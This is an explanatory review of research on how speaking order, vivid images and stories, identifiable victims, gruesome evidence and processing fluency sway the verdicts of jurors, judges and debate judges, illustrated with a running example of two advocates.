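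Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, similarly objected that the earlier research did not simulate courtroom procedure adequately. He kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of what they said. Simulated jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first and began with their most damaging testimony.

This result and Walker's could both be right, although people often cite them as opposites. Which side a court hears first is a separate question from which witness an advocate calls first. The side that goes last could have an advantage even if each side does best by opening with its strongest witness.

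The evidence on that second question is mixed. In 2005, Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein had mock jurors hear the same incriminating evidence from either the first witness or the last, and those who heard it last convicted more often. Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, notes that differences in what the jurors remembered partly explained the effect. The experiments in *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) used a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and more people convicted when a strong piece came last. A further experiment, with another case and six pieces of evidence, tested specifically for a primacy effect and found none.

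Engel and colleagues ran two experiments on the order of the two sides. In both, a company accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and an eyewitness identified the employee, but someone else had seen him soon after the theft somewhere that was hard to reach in time. Participants read each piece of evidence once and could not go back. Halfway through, the researchers asked about half of them which verdict they were leaning towards.

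The first experiment had 221 participants and compared a mixed order of evidence with one that put the incriminating evidence first. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, which describes the published version, reports conviction rates of 40% and 32%. That difference was not significant, but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt did differ significantly. The second experiment had 332 participants and added a group that first read the exculpatory evidence, which favoured the employee.

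| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted at the end | Convicted at the end, if not asked for a leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 33% | 28% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% | 41% |
| Exculpatory first | 12% | 58% | 55% |

(The last column follows from the coefficients of their regression.)

The side that people favoured halfway through did worse at the end. Stating a leaning did not significantly change the order effect, but with around 55 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate change.

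Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for their early bias and call it comforting news for criminal policy. But if people who read the incriminating evidence first had only corrected for its position, they should have convicted about as often as the mixed group. Instead, they convicted 12 percentage points less often. That looks more like an ordinary recency effect than like people becoming less sensitive to order.

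Legal training may not prevent the effect. For *Serial Effects of Evidence on Legal Decision-Making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent 1,831 Swiss criminal judges a filmed mock trial in which the order of three witnesses varied. Qiao and Lagnado list the study among those that found a recency effect.

### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because researchers ask for judgments at different times. Kerstholt and Jackson found in 1998 that mock jurors always showed recency when they estimated guilt after each piece of evidence. When they judged only at the end, they showed recency only if they also had background information. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the safe experiment who judged only at the end also showed recency. Perhaps reading each item once, with no chance to look back, led them to adjust their judgments as they read.

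Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports experiments by Carlson and Russo in which 126 students read a mock civil case and 122 people read a criminal one, noting which verdict they favoured as they went. Their tentative verdicts biased how they read the next piece of evidence, even though they had watched a video for real jurors that warned against hasty conclusions. This bias should help whoever speaks first. Most hearings probably involve both this bias and the extra influence of recent evidence, and the stronger effect determines which side gains.

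Order may affect jurors differently when they see an actual dispute rather than a list of facts. Spottswood expects primacy in American trials because lawyers work hard to make their evidence memorable, and because jury instructions or other business come between the evidence and the verdict. He expects recency when people have to decide immediately after hearing a lot of difficult evidence. If he is right, laboratory experiments in which people give a verdict as soon as they finish reading will favour the last speaker more than real trials would.

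The subject may also matter. In the research Mitchell reviews, familiar, controversial and interesting subjects tend to produce primacy, while dull and moderately unfamiliar ones tend to produce recency. A murder trial could fit either group, because jurors know the usual plot from television but have never heard of the defendant. Mitchell admits that he doesn't know how to apply the categories to criminal trials.

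### What can an opponent do about it?

If the drug's advocate speaks first, she can warn the judge that the final speech will seem stronger than it is. But the screening advocate can then use the final speech to dismiss her warning, so argument alone can't remove his advantage from speaking last.

A first speaker who can predict her opponent's arguments can reduce the advantage he gets from speaking last by answering them before he makes them. In a 1962 experiment with mock jurors, Chester Insko compared speeches that dealt with the other side's evidence with speeches that ignored it. A speech that dealt with the evidence had the advantage over one that ignored it, whether it came first or second. When both speeches were of the same kind, order made no difference. Mitchell cautions that the speeches may only have acknowledged the opposing case, whereas a real final speaker attacks it.

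An advocate who speaks last can also adapt her speech to what her opponent said. These experiments exclude that advantage because they usually give people the same texts in both orders. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) analyses a formal model in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call the same ones. In that model, a litigant may prefer to go second but never prefers to go first. This advantage doesn't depend on any bias in the judge, and it may even improve the verdict if it lets the advocate choose a more relevant reply.

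Making the judge accountable looks more like a real correction. In 1983, Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from a criminal case in different orders and found primacy, except among those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. People who learned this only after reading the evidence still showed primacy, so knowing in advance probably changed how people read the evidence rather than how they answered. Temple Law says that Lawson also found a study in which a warning about first impressions partly reduced primacy. It is less clear that either method works against recency, since a judge who guards against her first impression may give even more weight to the last speech.

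#### Alternating turns

The advocates could each take several short turns instead of giving one long speech. Suppose each splits the speech from the earlier example into two turns that, with no reply, would together have the same effect as the whole speech. By Hogarth and Einhorn's formula, the gap between the two speaking orders then falls from 0.16 to about 0.08. With four turns each, one advocate still speaks last, but that turn is much shorter and the gap falls to about 0.04.

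The mixed order in the safe experiments is the closest to a test, and it produced a conviction rate between those of the other two orders. But Engel and colleagues did not reverse the mixed order to see whether the last item still mattered. Short turns might also encourage the judge to update her opinion after each one, which produced recency in Qiao and Lagnado's experiment.

Spottswood proposes something similar for courts. A neutral person would open the trial with a "statement of the dispute" and decide the order of all the witnesses, so that neither side presented its whole case before the other began. He wants a random selection of courts to try this before anyone adopts it widely.

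#### Delaying the verdict

In Miller and Campbell's experiment, waiting a week before the verdict removed the recency effect that came from separating the speeches. But when the speeches came together, waiting produced a primacy effect. To choose the right delay, a court would have to know whether its judges favored the first or the last speaker, and by how much, and the research isn't precise enough for that. A long wait also makes judges forget some of the reasons they heard.

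A delay seems more useful if the judge can reread both speeches and has to write down her reasons. She could then consider the arguments in any order. The trial experiments mostly didn't let people do this, so the precaution is reasonable but untested.

#### Averaging over opposite orders

Researchers usually *counterbalance* the order, giving half of the participants one order and half the other. An institution with many judges could do the same. At the conviction rates in the safe experiment, half of the judges would convict 33% of the time and the other half 58%, for an average of about 45%, the same as in the mixed order.

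Averaging offsets the effect of order but doesn't remove it. At least 25 of every 100 judges would still have given a different verdict with the arguments in the other order, so by the minimum-error rule at least one verdict in eight is wrong.

With only one judge, order effects can't even offset each other. The institution can toss a coin to decide who speaks last, but the outcome of the case may then depend on the toss. Likewise, Bruine de Bruin (2005) argues in *Save the last dance for me* that random order in competitions with juries gives every contestant the same chance of a good position but cannot reduce order effects.

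If the two halves of a counterbalanced panel reach clearly different verdicts, the institution also learns that order has influenced that case. It could then bring the judges together and ask them to explain the difference, which an institution with a single speaking order would never discover.

### From guilt to moral verdicts

In most of these experiments, mock jurors had to decide whether somebody had committed a crime, based on uncertain clues and many details they had to remember. In the case of the ten patients, both advocates may accept every fact and disagree only about how much a promise counts against thirty additional lives. A judge can easily keep those two considerations in mind. Recency should be weaker in this case to the extent that it comes from forgetting earlier evidence, as it partly did for Costabile and Klein's jurors.

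The belief-adjustment model is easier to apply to moral arguments, because it depends on how people revise an opinion, which could be a moral one. But people often disagree about how strong a moral consideration is. Speaking order is more likely to matter when the judge finds both considerations serious and has no settled view.

Many moral disputes are also familiar and controversial, and Mitchell's sources associate these conditions with primacy. Lund found that the first side did better on questions about marriage and tariffs, which were closer to such disputes than a theft from a safe is.

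Sentencing involves more moral judgment, because a professional judge has to decide how much punishment an offender deserves. Spottswood cites work by Birte Englich and her colleagues, who describe having the last word as a hidden disadvantage for the defence and suggest that the defence should recommend a sentence first. The prosecutor's number can become the starting point for everyone who speaks afterwards, including the defence lawyer. The first speaker's figure could have the same effect in a moral dispute about how much compensation someone is owed. When people give a yes-or-no verdict on an unfamiliar case straight after the speeches, they seem more likely to favour the last speaker, but the trial experiments don't show how large that effect would be.

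## Do vivid stories and images change moral verdicts?

*Vividness* is the concrete, emotional or pictorial quality of information, apart from what it proves. The drug's advocate can tell the judge that ten patients will lose their treatment, or she can show a photograph of one of them at her daughter's wedding. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect of vividness on persuasion "weak if existent at all", though most people would expect the photograph to be more persuasive. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) set out to check that conclusion against later experiments.

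The effect of vividness is hard to test because a vivid message usually contains more information than a plain one. A photograph of a patient may show how thin she is, and a story may reveal that she has children. If judges then change their verdict, they may be responding to those facts rather than to the vividness. A fair test needs a vivid version and a plain version that state the same facts.

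Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis covered 43 experiments and 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had an average effect of d = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on stated intentions. These effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22 when the researchers removed the most extreme results. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the meta-analysis left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving averages. Some experiments also compared a personal story with statistics, so the two versions didn't contain the same information. Nearly all the messages were about health or commercial products, and vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was pleasant than when it was a threat such as HIV.

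Vivid material can also backfire. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, presented messages on two social issues as if by accident, so people had no particular reason to concentrate. Under those conditions, colourful language and striking metaphors made the messages less memorable and less persuasive, apparently because they distracted people from the argument. A debate judge has been told to pay attention, so she may be less easily distracted. Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the vividness did not change their own attitudes any further. An advocate who asks her friends whether a photograph is persuasive may therefore get a misleading answer.

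### One hungry child or millions

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to people known only as numbers. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested it without adding any personal details. In a game, participants who had kept their money could share it with one of those who had lost theirs. They gave significantly more if the recipient's number had already been drawn than if the draw was still to come. In a second test, people gave more to a housing charity when told by letter that a family "has been selected" than when told that one "will be selected", although neither letter named the family.

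The best-known experiments used more vivid material. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing hunger. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

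| | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, the gap between the two letters was equivalent to a d of almost 0.9. The lesson nearly closed it, but only by making people less generous to Rokia. Small and colleagues suspected that participants had taken "more to specific victims" as a hint to give less, so they ran a second experiment in which half the lessons described people as giving less to statistical victims. The wording made no significant difference.

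In another of their experiments, 159 people read about Rokia, the statistics or both, and gave an average of $2.38, $1.14 and $1.43 respectively. Adding Rokia's story to the statistics raised gifts by only 29 cents, a difference that chance could easily explain. This looks more like correction than offsetting, because the statistics seem to have made people less sensitive to her story. But each group had only about 53 people, so the margin of error is roughly 70 cents.

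Later research has cast doubt on the whole effect. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of only 0.05 (d = 0.1) between identifying the victim and helping. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as a request for money alongside a photograph of one poor child who was not to blame for being poor. Rokia's letter met most of these conditions, so its result should have been easy to replicate, but Maier and colleagues tried and found no support for the effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists their estimate as zero, with an interval whose upper end is equivalent to a d of about 0.11.

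In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people had been more willing to help one identified victim than one unidentified victim. The preregistered replication, with 2,003 Americans, also failed to find the effect, as people were about equally willing to contribute to either victim.

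If the true d is about 0.1, identifying the victim would raise support for one side in an evenly divided pool of judges from 50% to about 55%. This is only a rough guide, since donors choose an amount and judges choose a side.

The number of victims may matter separately from whether any of them is named. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help, a pattern called *compassion fade*. This effect would work against the screening advocate, whose best argument is that he can save more people.

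Even so, people in these experiments usually saw one appeal and decided how much to give, while a debate judge sees both options. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, described by Small and colleagues, people gave more to a single identified victim than to an identified group when they saw only one of the two, but gave similar amounts to each when they could give to either or both. So an opponent who gets the judge to compare the victims directly may remove much of any advantage the single victim had.

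### Gruesome photographs in mock trials

Photographs of a murder victim's injuries can show how the victim died, but usually not who the killer was. If the photographs make jurors more likely to convict when the evidence against the defendant is the same, it is fairly safe to call that an error.

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave mock jurors either gruesome or plain verbal evidence, along with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The gruesome verbal evidence affected neither emotions nor convictions. Jurors who saw gruesome photographs felt angrier at the defendant than those who saw none. But both kinds of photograph significantly raised the conviction rate compared with no photographs, to 41.2% for gruesome ones and 38.2% for neutral ones.

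The gruesomeness therefore added only three points, a d of about 0.07. Most of the effect came from having any photograph. A neutral picture may have helped people follow the evidence, or it may have made the prosecution's case feel better supported than it was. Comparing a gruesome photograph with no photograph mixes these possible effects with the effect of gruesomeness. Grady and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in their meta-analysis by comparing gruesome photographs with neutral ones. They found that gruesome photographs produce more guilty verdicts, but that the effect is small.

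Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had found a much larger difference in an earlier experiment. Among mock jurors given the same incriminating evidence, 34.4% of those who also received gruesome evidence convicted, compared with 13.9% of those who did not. All of them had received the standard New South Wales instructions on reasonable doubt. At least one verdict in ten was wrong by the minimum-error rule.

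Colour seems to matter too. The psychologist Jessica Salerno found that gruesome colour photographs of a murder victim made mock jurors more likely to convict by arousing disgust, but black-and-white versions did not make them more likely to convict. Jacobs concludes in *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* that courts could show jurors the black-and-white version, which would remove much of the bias while keeping most of the information.

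Salerno also predicted that colour pictures would make jurors less sensitive to strong evidence for the defence, because people who feel disgusted want someone to blame and have trouble taking in facts that point the other way. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* reports that her first experiment supported her hypotheses. If this prediction is right, a gruesome photograph helps the prosecution and also makes defence evidence less effective, so the defence could not make up for the photograph just by having good evidence.

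### Picturing the harm

People can also supply the images themselves. Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene studied this in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012), using dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. According to Greene in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012), people hear a description, picture the event and then respond emotionally to the picture.

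In the first of three experiments, Amit and Greene used matched visual and verbal memory tasks to measure whether each participant thought more easily in images or in words. Those who thought more visually disapproved more of sacrificing one person for the greater good. This alone can't show that imagery caused the disapproval, since visual thinkers may differ from other people in other ways. The second experiment gave better evidence of causation. People who did a distracting visual task while judging the dilemmas disapproved less than those who did a verbal task or none. The third experiment suggested that imagery has this effect because people tend to visualise the harmful act more than the lives it saves.

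This may be partly why people's verdicts on the footbridge case are so hard to shift. It is easy to picture a man falling from a bridge, but harder to picture the rescue of the five workmen, because they look like any other five workmen going home safely.

In the case of the ten patients, the harm is likewise easier to picture than the benefit. A judge can imagine a patient whose medicine has stopped arriving, but the forty people saved by screening feel well and may never know they were in danger. However, Amit and Greene studied harm used as a means, and the patients' deaths would be a side effect of the screening programme, so the findings may not fully apply here.

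We also can't tell from the results which judgments are better. Interfering with people's imagination made them more willing to accept the sacrifice, but that would be an improvement only if the sacrifice was right.

### Sympathy and professional judges

In earlier experiments, feelings about the people in a case had influenced mock jurors. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) found that such feelings also influenced professional judges, who are supposed to put sympathy aside. The three researchers sum up their work by saying that judging is not "law all the way down" in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

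The law professor Terry Maroney, in *Why Choose?* (2015), agrees that the experiments give strong evidence that simply liking or disliking someone can sway rulings on questions that ought to depend only on the law. But Maroney rejects the contrast between heart and head, because the experiments tested a general feeling of like or dislike and reveal little about the other roles that emotion plays in judging. Anger at a cruel act, for instance, is a response to something about the act.

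That distinction matters more for moral verdicts than for legal ones. A defendant's likeability is plainly irrelevant to what a word in a statute means. In a moral dispute, the judge may have to decide how much someone's suffering should count, and it is harder to say in advance that her sympathy is irrelevant. The research does suggest that an institution can't solve the problem by appointing professional judges and telling them to be impartial.

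### Do stories persuade better than arguments?

In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) ran four experiments comparing stories with arguments as ways to raise donations. People read philosophical arguments for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or a control text such as a passage from a school physics book. Schwitzgebel later wrote in Nautilus that the moving stories raised donations significantly above the control, but that the arguments never did.

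Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) had more success with an argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. They used Peter Singer's comparison between ignoring distant poverty and leaving a child to drown in a shallow pond, and added that people's preference for helping those nearby is a product of evolution and doesn't deserve much trust. In a preregistered experiment, this argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a well-tested appeal with a picture of one needy child.

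Schwitzgebel wondered whether his arguments had been too weak, so he and Cushman held a contest for relatively dry arguments. They received 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. In the follow-up, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments. Those who read an argument gave about a dollar more.

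The contest winner, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, shows how hard it is to separate argument from vivid imagery. According to The Splintered Mind (2024), Schwitzgebel's blog, it explains that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind, then asks readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. This is an argument from consistency, but it also asks parents to imagine their child going blind. Singer's pond example is also vivid, so a researcher who compares such an argument with a photograph is partly comparing one vivid appeal with another.

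*Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) summarizes the earlier evidence, fairly it seems, as showing that emotional appeals can get people to donate while rational appeals vary in how well they work. An advocate with an ordinary argument would probably do better to add a story, but a good argument can work without one. Nobody argued against the appeals in these experiments, so the results can't show which kind still persuades people after a reply. An opponent can dispute the claim an argument makes but has nothing to deny in a story that is sad and true.

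### When both sides have something vivid

In American death penalty trials, both sides can present vivid evidence after a conviction. The victim's relatives may describe how the death has affected them in a *victim impact statement*, and the defence presents mitigating evidence, such as a childhood of abuse. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Effect of Victim Impact Evidence in Capital Trials* describes an experiment in which 135 people watched a video of a real trial. Of those who saw the victim impact evidence, 62.5% would have imposed a death sentence, compared with 17.5% of those who watched a version without it.

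That is a d of about 1.1, somewhat larger than the original gap between the Rokia letter and the statistics. But the statements also told people how much harm the murder had caused, and someone who thinks punishment should depend on harm has a reason to take that into account. The experiment compared a trial with the statements to a trial without them, so it can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the emotion. The US Supreme Court has allowed such statements as evidence since 1991.

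*The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* tested emotional testimony for the defence as well as the prosecution. Mock jurors heard a victim impact statement, an "execution impact statement" about what losing the defendant would mean, both, or neither. The experiment also varied whether the evidence favoured a harsh or a lenient sentence. The strength of the evidence had a strong influence on decisions, but neither kind of statement did. This is encouraging, but because the statements had little effect, it doesn't tell us whether one side's emotional testimony can cancel the other's.

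The type of emotion may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, 581 people watched the sentencing phase of a capital trial. Angry statements increased death sentences, but sad ones did not. People who became angry while watching were also more likely to choose death, while those who became sad were not. Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue that anger can make jurors less open to the defence's case. If so, a sad statement from the defence may not offset an angry victim impact statement, even if both are equally moving.

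This would give the side that wants punishment a built-in advantage, since it can point to a wrongdoer and the defence usually can't. The advantage may also depend on who the victim was. Phalen, Salerno and Nadler showed White mock jurors a photograph of a murder victim alive and happy, followed by gruesome evidence of the murder. The combination increased moral emotions such as anger when the victim was White, but there was no sign that it did so for victims of other races. Letting both sides show photographs would not make them equal if the same kind of photograph moves judges more for some people than for others.

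### A named patient against forty strangers

Suppose the drug's advocate tells the judges about Maria, one of the ten patients, and shows them her photograph, and support for the drug rises from 50% to 60%. The screening advocate can't name any of the forty, but he can tell the judges about Daniel, who died last year of a disease that the programme would have caught. Charities do much the same when they choose one child to represent a general cause.

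If Daniel's story lowers support for the drug by *x* points, the screening option ends up with 40 + *x* percent. The opponent could instead explain to the judges that a named person tends to attract more sympathy than an unnamed one. If this works as exposing the wording did in the earlier example, the judges ignore both stories, the explanation costs him three points of speaking time, and he gets 47%. He does better by telling Daniel's story if

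40 + *x* > 47, or *x* > 7.

If telling Daniel's story adds nine points for the screening option, both advocates will tell stories and neither will warn the judges. Both sides then exploit the judges' weakness for stories, even though the screening option's 49% looks almost like the result of a fair hearing. If Daniel's story adds only four points, telling it gets the screening advocate 44%, and that advocate does better by warning the judges.

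Daniel's story may well persuade judges less than Maria's, however skilfully the advocate tells it, because he is already dead and the programme can't save him, while the decision will affect Maria. In Small and Loewenstein's experiments, people gave more to a recipient who had already been chosen, even when they knew nothing else about the person. If that result holds up, the ten patients have an advantage even if the judges have never seen a photograph of them. Conclusions that help people already in need would then have a built-in advantage over conclusions that prevent harm to people nobody can identify yet, such as future victims of pollution or epidemics.

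The screening advocate can also reduce the part of the imbalance that comes from proportions. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) and other studies found that people respond to the proportion of a group that an action would save as well as to the number. The drug saves ten patients out of ten, but if the programme screens 20,000 people, the forty it saves sound like almost nobody. The advocate can also truthfully describe them as all forty of the people who would otherwise die. Giving the judge both denominators would be fairer still, and would leave her less to fill in herself.

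Warning the judge is riskier than the calculation suggests. The lesson that cut gifts to Rokia did not increase gifts to the statistical victims, and Small and colleagues worried that it had taught people to be callous. This would matter less in a debate, where the judge has to help one group or the other and can't keep the money. A judge who becomes indifferent to both groups may still decide by counting the people in each. But Maier and colleagues could not find the original effect, so we have little reason to be confident about how well a warning would remove it.

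### Emotion as evidence

Not every emotional response distorts judgment. Bandes and Salerno argue that whether emotion interferes with a decision depends on which emotion the evidence arouses, how that emotion affects people's thinking and what the decision is meant to achieve. Salerno told ASU News that it is complicated to say when emotion is informative and when it is biasing (*ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials*, 2017).

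According to The Jury Expert, if emotional evidence makes jurors more punitive because it tells them something new about the harm, the law treats the effect as legitimate. The evidence may count as prejudicial if it raises jurors' emotions without adding information, or if the extra emotion outweighs the information. A judge in a moral dispute could apply the same test by asking what she learned from seeing Maria's photograph.

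The judge might have known that the disease was fatal without appreciating what its last months are like. That is relevant, and she may never have thought about it when reading a mortality figure. But if the forty people face a similar illness, the screening advocate could reply that whatever the judge learned from the photograph about Maria's suffering will also be true of each of them if the programme doesn't go ahead. This reply accepts the information in the opponent's evidence but says that it applies to both sides. No experiment here tested the reply, and compassion fade suggests that a judge may find it hard to feel proportionately more for forty people than for one.

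Small and colleagues point out that we can't tell from consistency alone whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. Someone who is moved by Rokia and bored by a report on millions of hungry people may be responding appropriately to Rokia. Small and colleagues also suspect that people sometimes feel too little at first, for instance about victims from another country or social class, and that more careful thought could then make them more generous. A judge who distrusts all emotion would sympathize less with Maria but no more with the forty, and would have one less way to notice what any of them stand to lose.

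## Do easy and repeated claims seem more acceptable?

Clear print, a familiar accent, simple words or repetition can make a claim feel easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. People usually notice the ease but not its cause, so they may treat it as a sign that the claim is sound.

Judging whether a statement is true by how easy it is to process often works. Familiar statements are easier to process than new ones, and a statement that people keep meeting is probably true more often than one they have never met. But a statement can also be easy to process for reasons unrelated to its truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly blended into it. People were more likely to judge a statement true if it stood out.

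Ease affects liking and confidence too. Piotr Winkielman and John Cacioppo found in 2001 that people's smiling muscles became more active when they looked at drawings that were easy to recognise. And people asked for two arguments in favour of a policy tend to end up favouring it more than people asked for eight. The second group has more arguments in mind, but they seem to take the difficulty of finding the last few as a sign that the case is weak. In principle, an advocate could exploit this by challenging the judge to think of ten good reasons for the other side.

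How easy a statement feels seems to matter less than whether it feels easier than the statements before it. In 2008, Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke showed people a series of statements in high or low contrast. High-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. In a later experiment by the same group, repeated statements seemed truer when they were mixed with new ones, but repetition made no difference when every statement was a repeat.

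One explanation is that people notice changes more than steady conditions and have more reason to respond to them. If every page so far has been blurry, the blur on the next page is no evidence about the claim printed there. Expectations matter in the same way. Hansen and Wänke gave people a series of tasks that became steadily harder or steadily easier, ending with a request for two or eight arguments about Internet voting. The number of arguments affected people's opinions only if this last task was easier or harder than the series had led them to expect.

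If this carries over to debates, clarity should help a speech most when it follows a confusing one, and should help neither advocate when both are equally clear.

### Does hard-to-read text change moral judgments?

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, gave people descriptions of moral violations, such as a family eating its dead dog, in easy or difficult print. People judged a violation less wrong when its description was easier to read than the ones before it, and more wrong when it was harder. This fits the idea that easy reading is pleasant and that people mistake some of that pleasure for a reaction to the act.

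Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, tried to replicate the result in five studies with 694 people. They varied the text's background, font and word spacing, but did not find the effect in any of the studies. People's feelings about the act itself strongly influenced their ratings.

Two other groups found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) gave people descriptions of companies behaving well or badly, set in either plain Arial or a font that imitates brush handwriting. People rated how ethical the behaviour was on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, with 470 people in Algeria and France, bad behaviour received an average rating of 2.13 in the plain font and 2.49 in the brush font. In the second, with 503 people and a story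 about a car company, the ratings were 1.81 and 2.29. The effect sizes (d) were roughly 0.26 and 0.37. The font made no significant difference to ratings of good behaviour.

Grolleau and colleagues think that difficult text slows people down, so that they rely less on their first emotional reaction and consider what might excuse the company, such as the need to protect jobs. But in the second experiment, people's answers about how carefully they had thought explained at most about a seventh of the font's effect, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. Some people may instead have struggled with the brush font and given answers nearer the middle of the scale, which would raise the ratings of bad companies and lower those of good ones. The good companies' ratings did fall slightly, from 5.45 to 5.36 and from 6.10 to 5.98, though chance could explain both changes.

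Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, also expected difficult text to make people deliberate. They gave 51 psychology students dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. The utilitarian choice is to save more lives. Each student read some dilemmas in ordinary print and others in pale grey italics, and rated the sacrifice in each on a six-point scale. The average rating was 3.01 for ordinary print and 3.29 for grey italics.

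However, the difference appeared only among the students who read the grey italics first. Those who started with ordinary print gave the same average rating in both fonts. When Spears and colleagues compared ratings of only the first set of dilemmas each student read, the averages were 2.96 and 3.61. The two groups had just 25 and 26 students, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the observed difference.

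Difficult print made wrongdoing seem worse in one experiment, less bad in others and no different in the five replications. Either effect could be explained, since difficulty might be unpleasant or might encourage careful thought. Each positive result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if only one direction could be explained.

### What the failure of hard fonts on maths problems tells us

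The theory that difficult print makes people think harder rests largely on a 2007 study by Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave forty Princeton students three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, students had to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Students who read the problems in a faint, difficult font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

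Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the study by Alter and colleagues with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across 7,367 people, the average was 1.43 correct answers in the normal font and 1.42 in the difficult one. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers in the difficult font to 0.05 more, so even the largest benefit in that range is about a tenth of what Alter and colleagues reported.

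The combined data also suggest that the original 2007 study probably had, by chance, an unusually weak comparison group. Its whole effect came from the widget problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it.

Alter and colleagues later suggested that the font helps only people who can solve the problems once they think harder. But Meyer and colleagues found that it made no difference among Yale students, people who scored well on an intelligence test, or people who could solve all three problems after a hint. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, whatever the participants' skill with numbers. Meyer and colleagues thought that hard-to-read fonts might still help people remember what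 they read, but a later meta-analysis, *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, found no benefit for learning.

This doesn't strictly refute the moral studies, because people might think longer about a moral question without getting better at maths. Meyer and colleagues did find that people took slightly longer over the difficult font (about 53 seconds rather than 50), but the extra three seconds could just be the time it takes to read faint print. There is no good evidence that difficult fonts make people deliberate, and the results on companies and dilemmas are too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence on their own.

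Debate organisers can guard against any effect of legibility by printing both sides' arguments in the same clear type. If one side's material is harder to read for an accidental reason, telling judges so may be enough to correct for it. Nathan Novemsky and colleagues found in 2007 that hard-to-read print stopped influencing people's choices once they realised that the font was causing the difficulty.

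### Repeated wrongdoing seems truer but less bad

The evidence on repetition is better. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, a pattern called the *illusory truth effect*. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) tested how repetition affects moral judgments in seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants read descriptions of wrongs, including business misconduct, sharing fake news and everyday bad behaviour. They judged a wrong less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description.

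The likely reason is that people get less angry each time they encounter the same wrong. Effron found that people felt less negative about the repeated wrongs, and those with weaker feelings judged the wrongs less harshly. When he told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, the effect disappeared.

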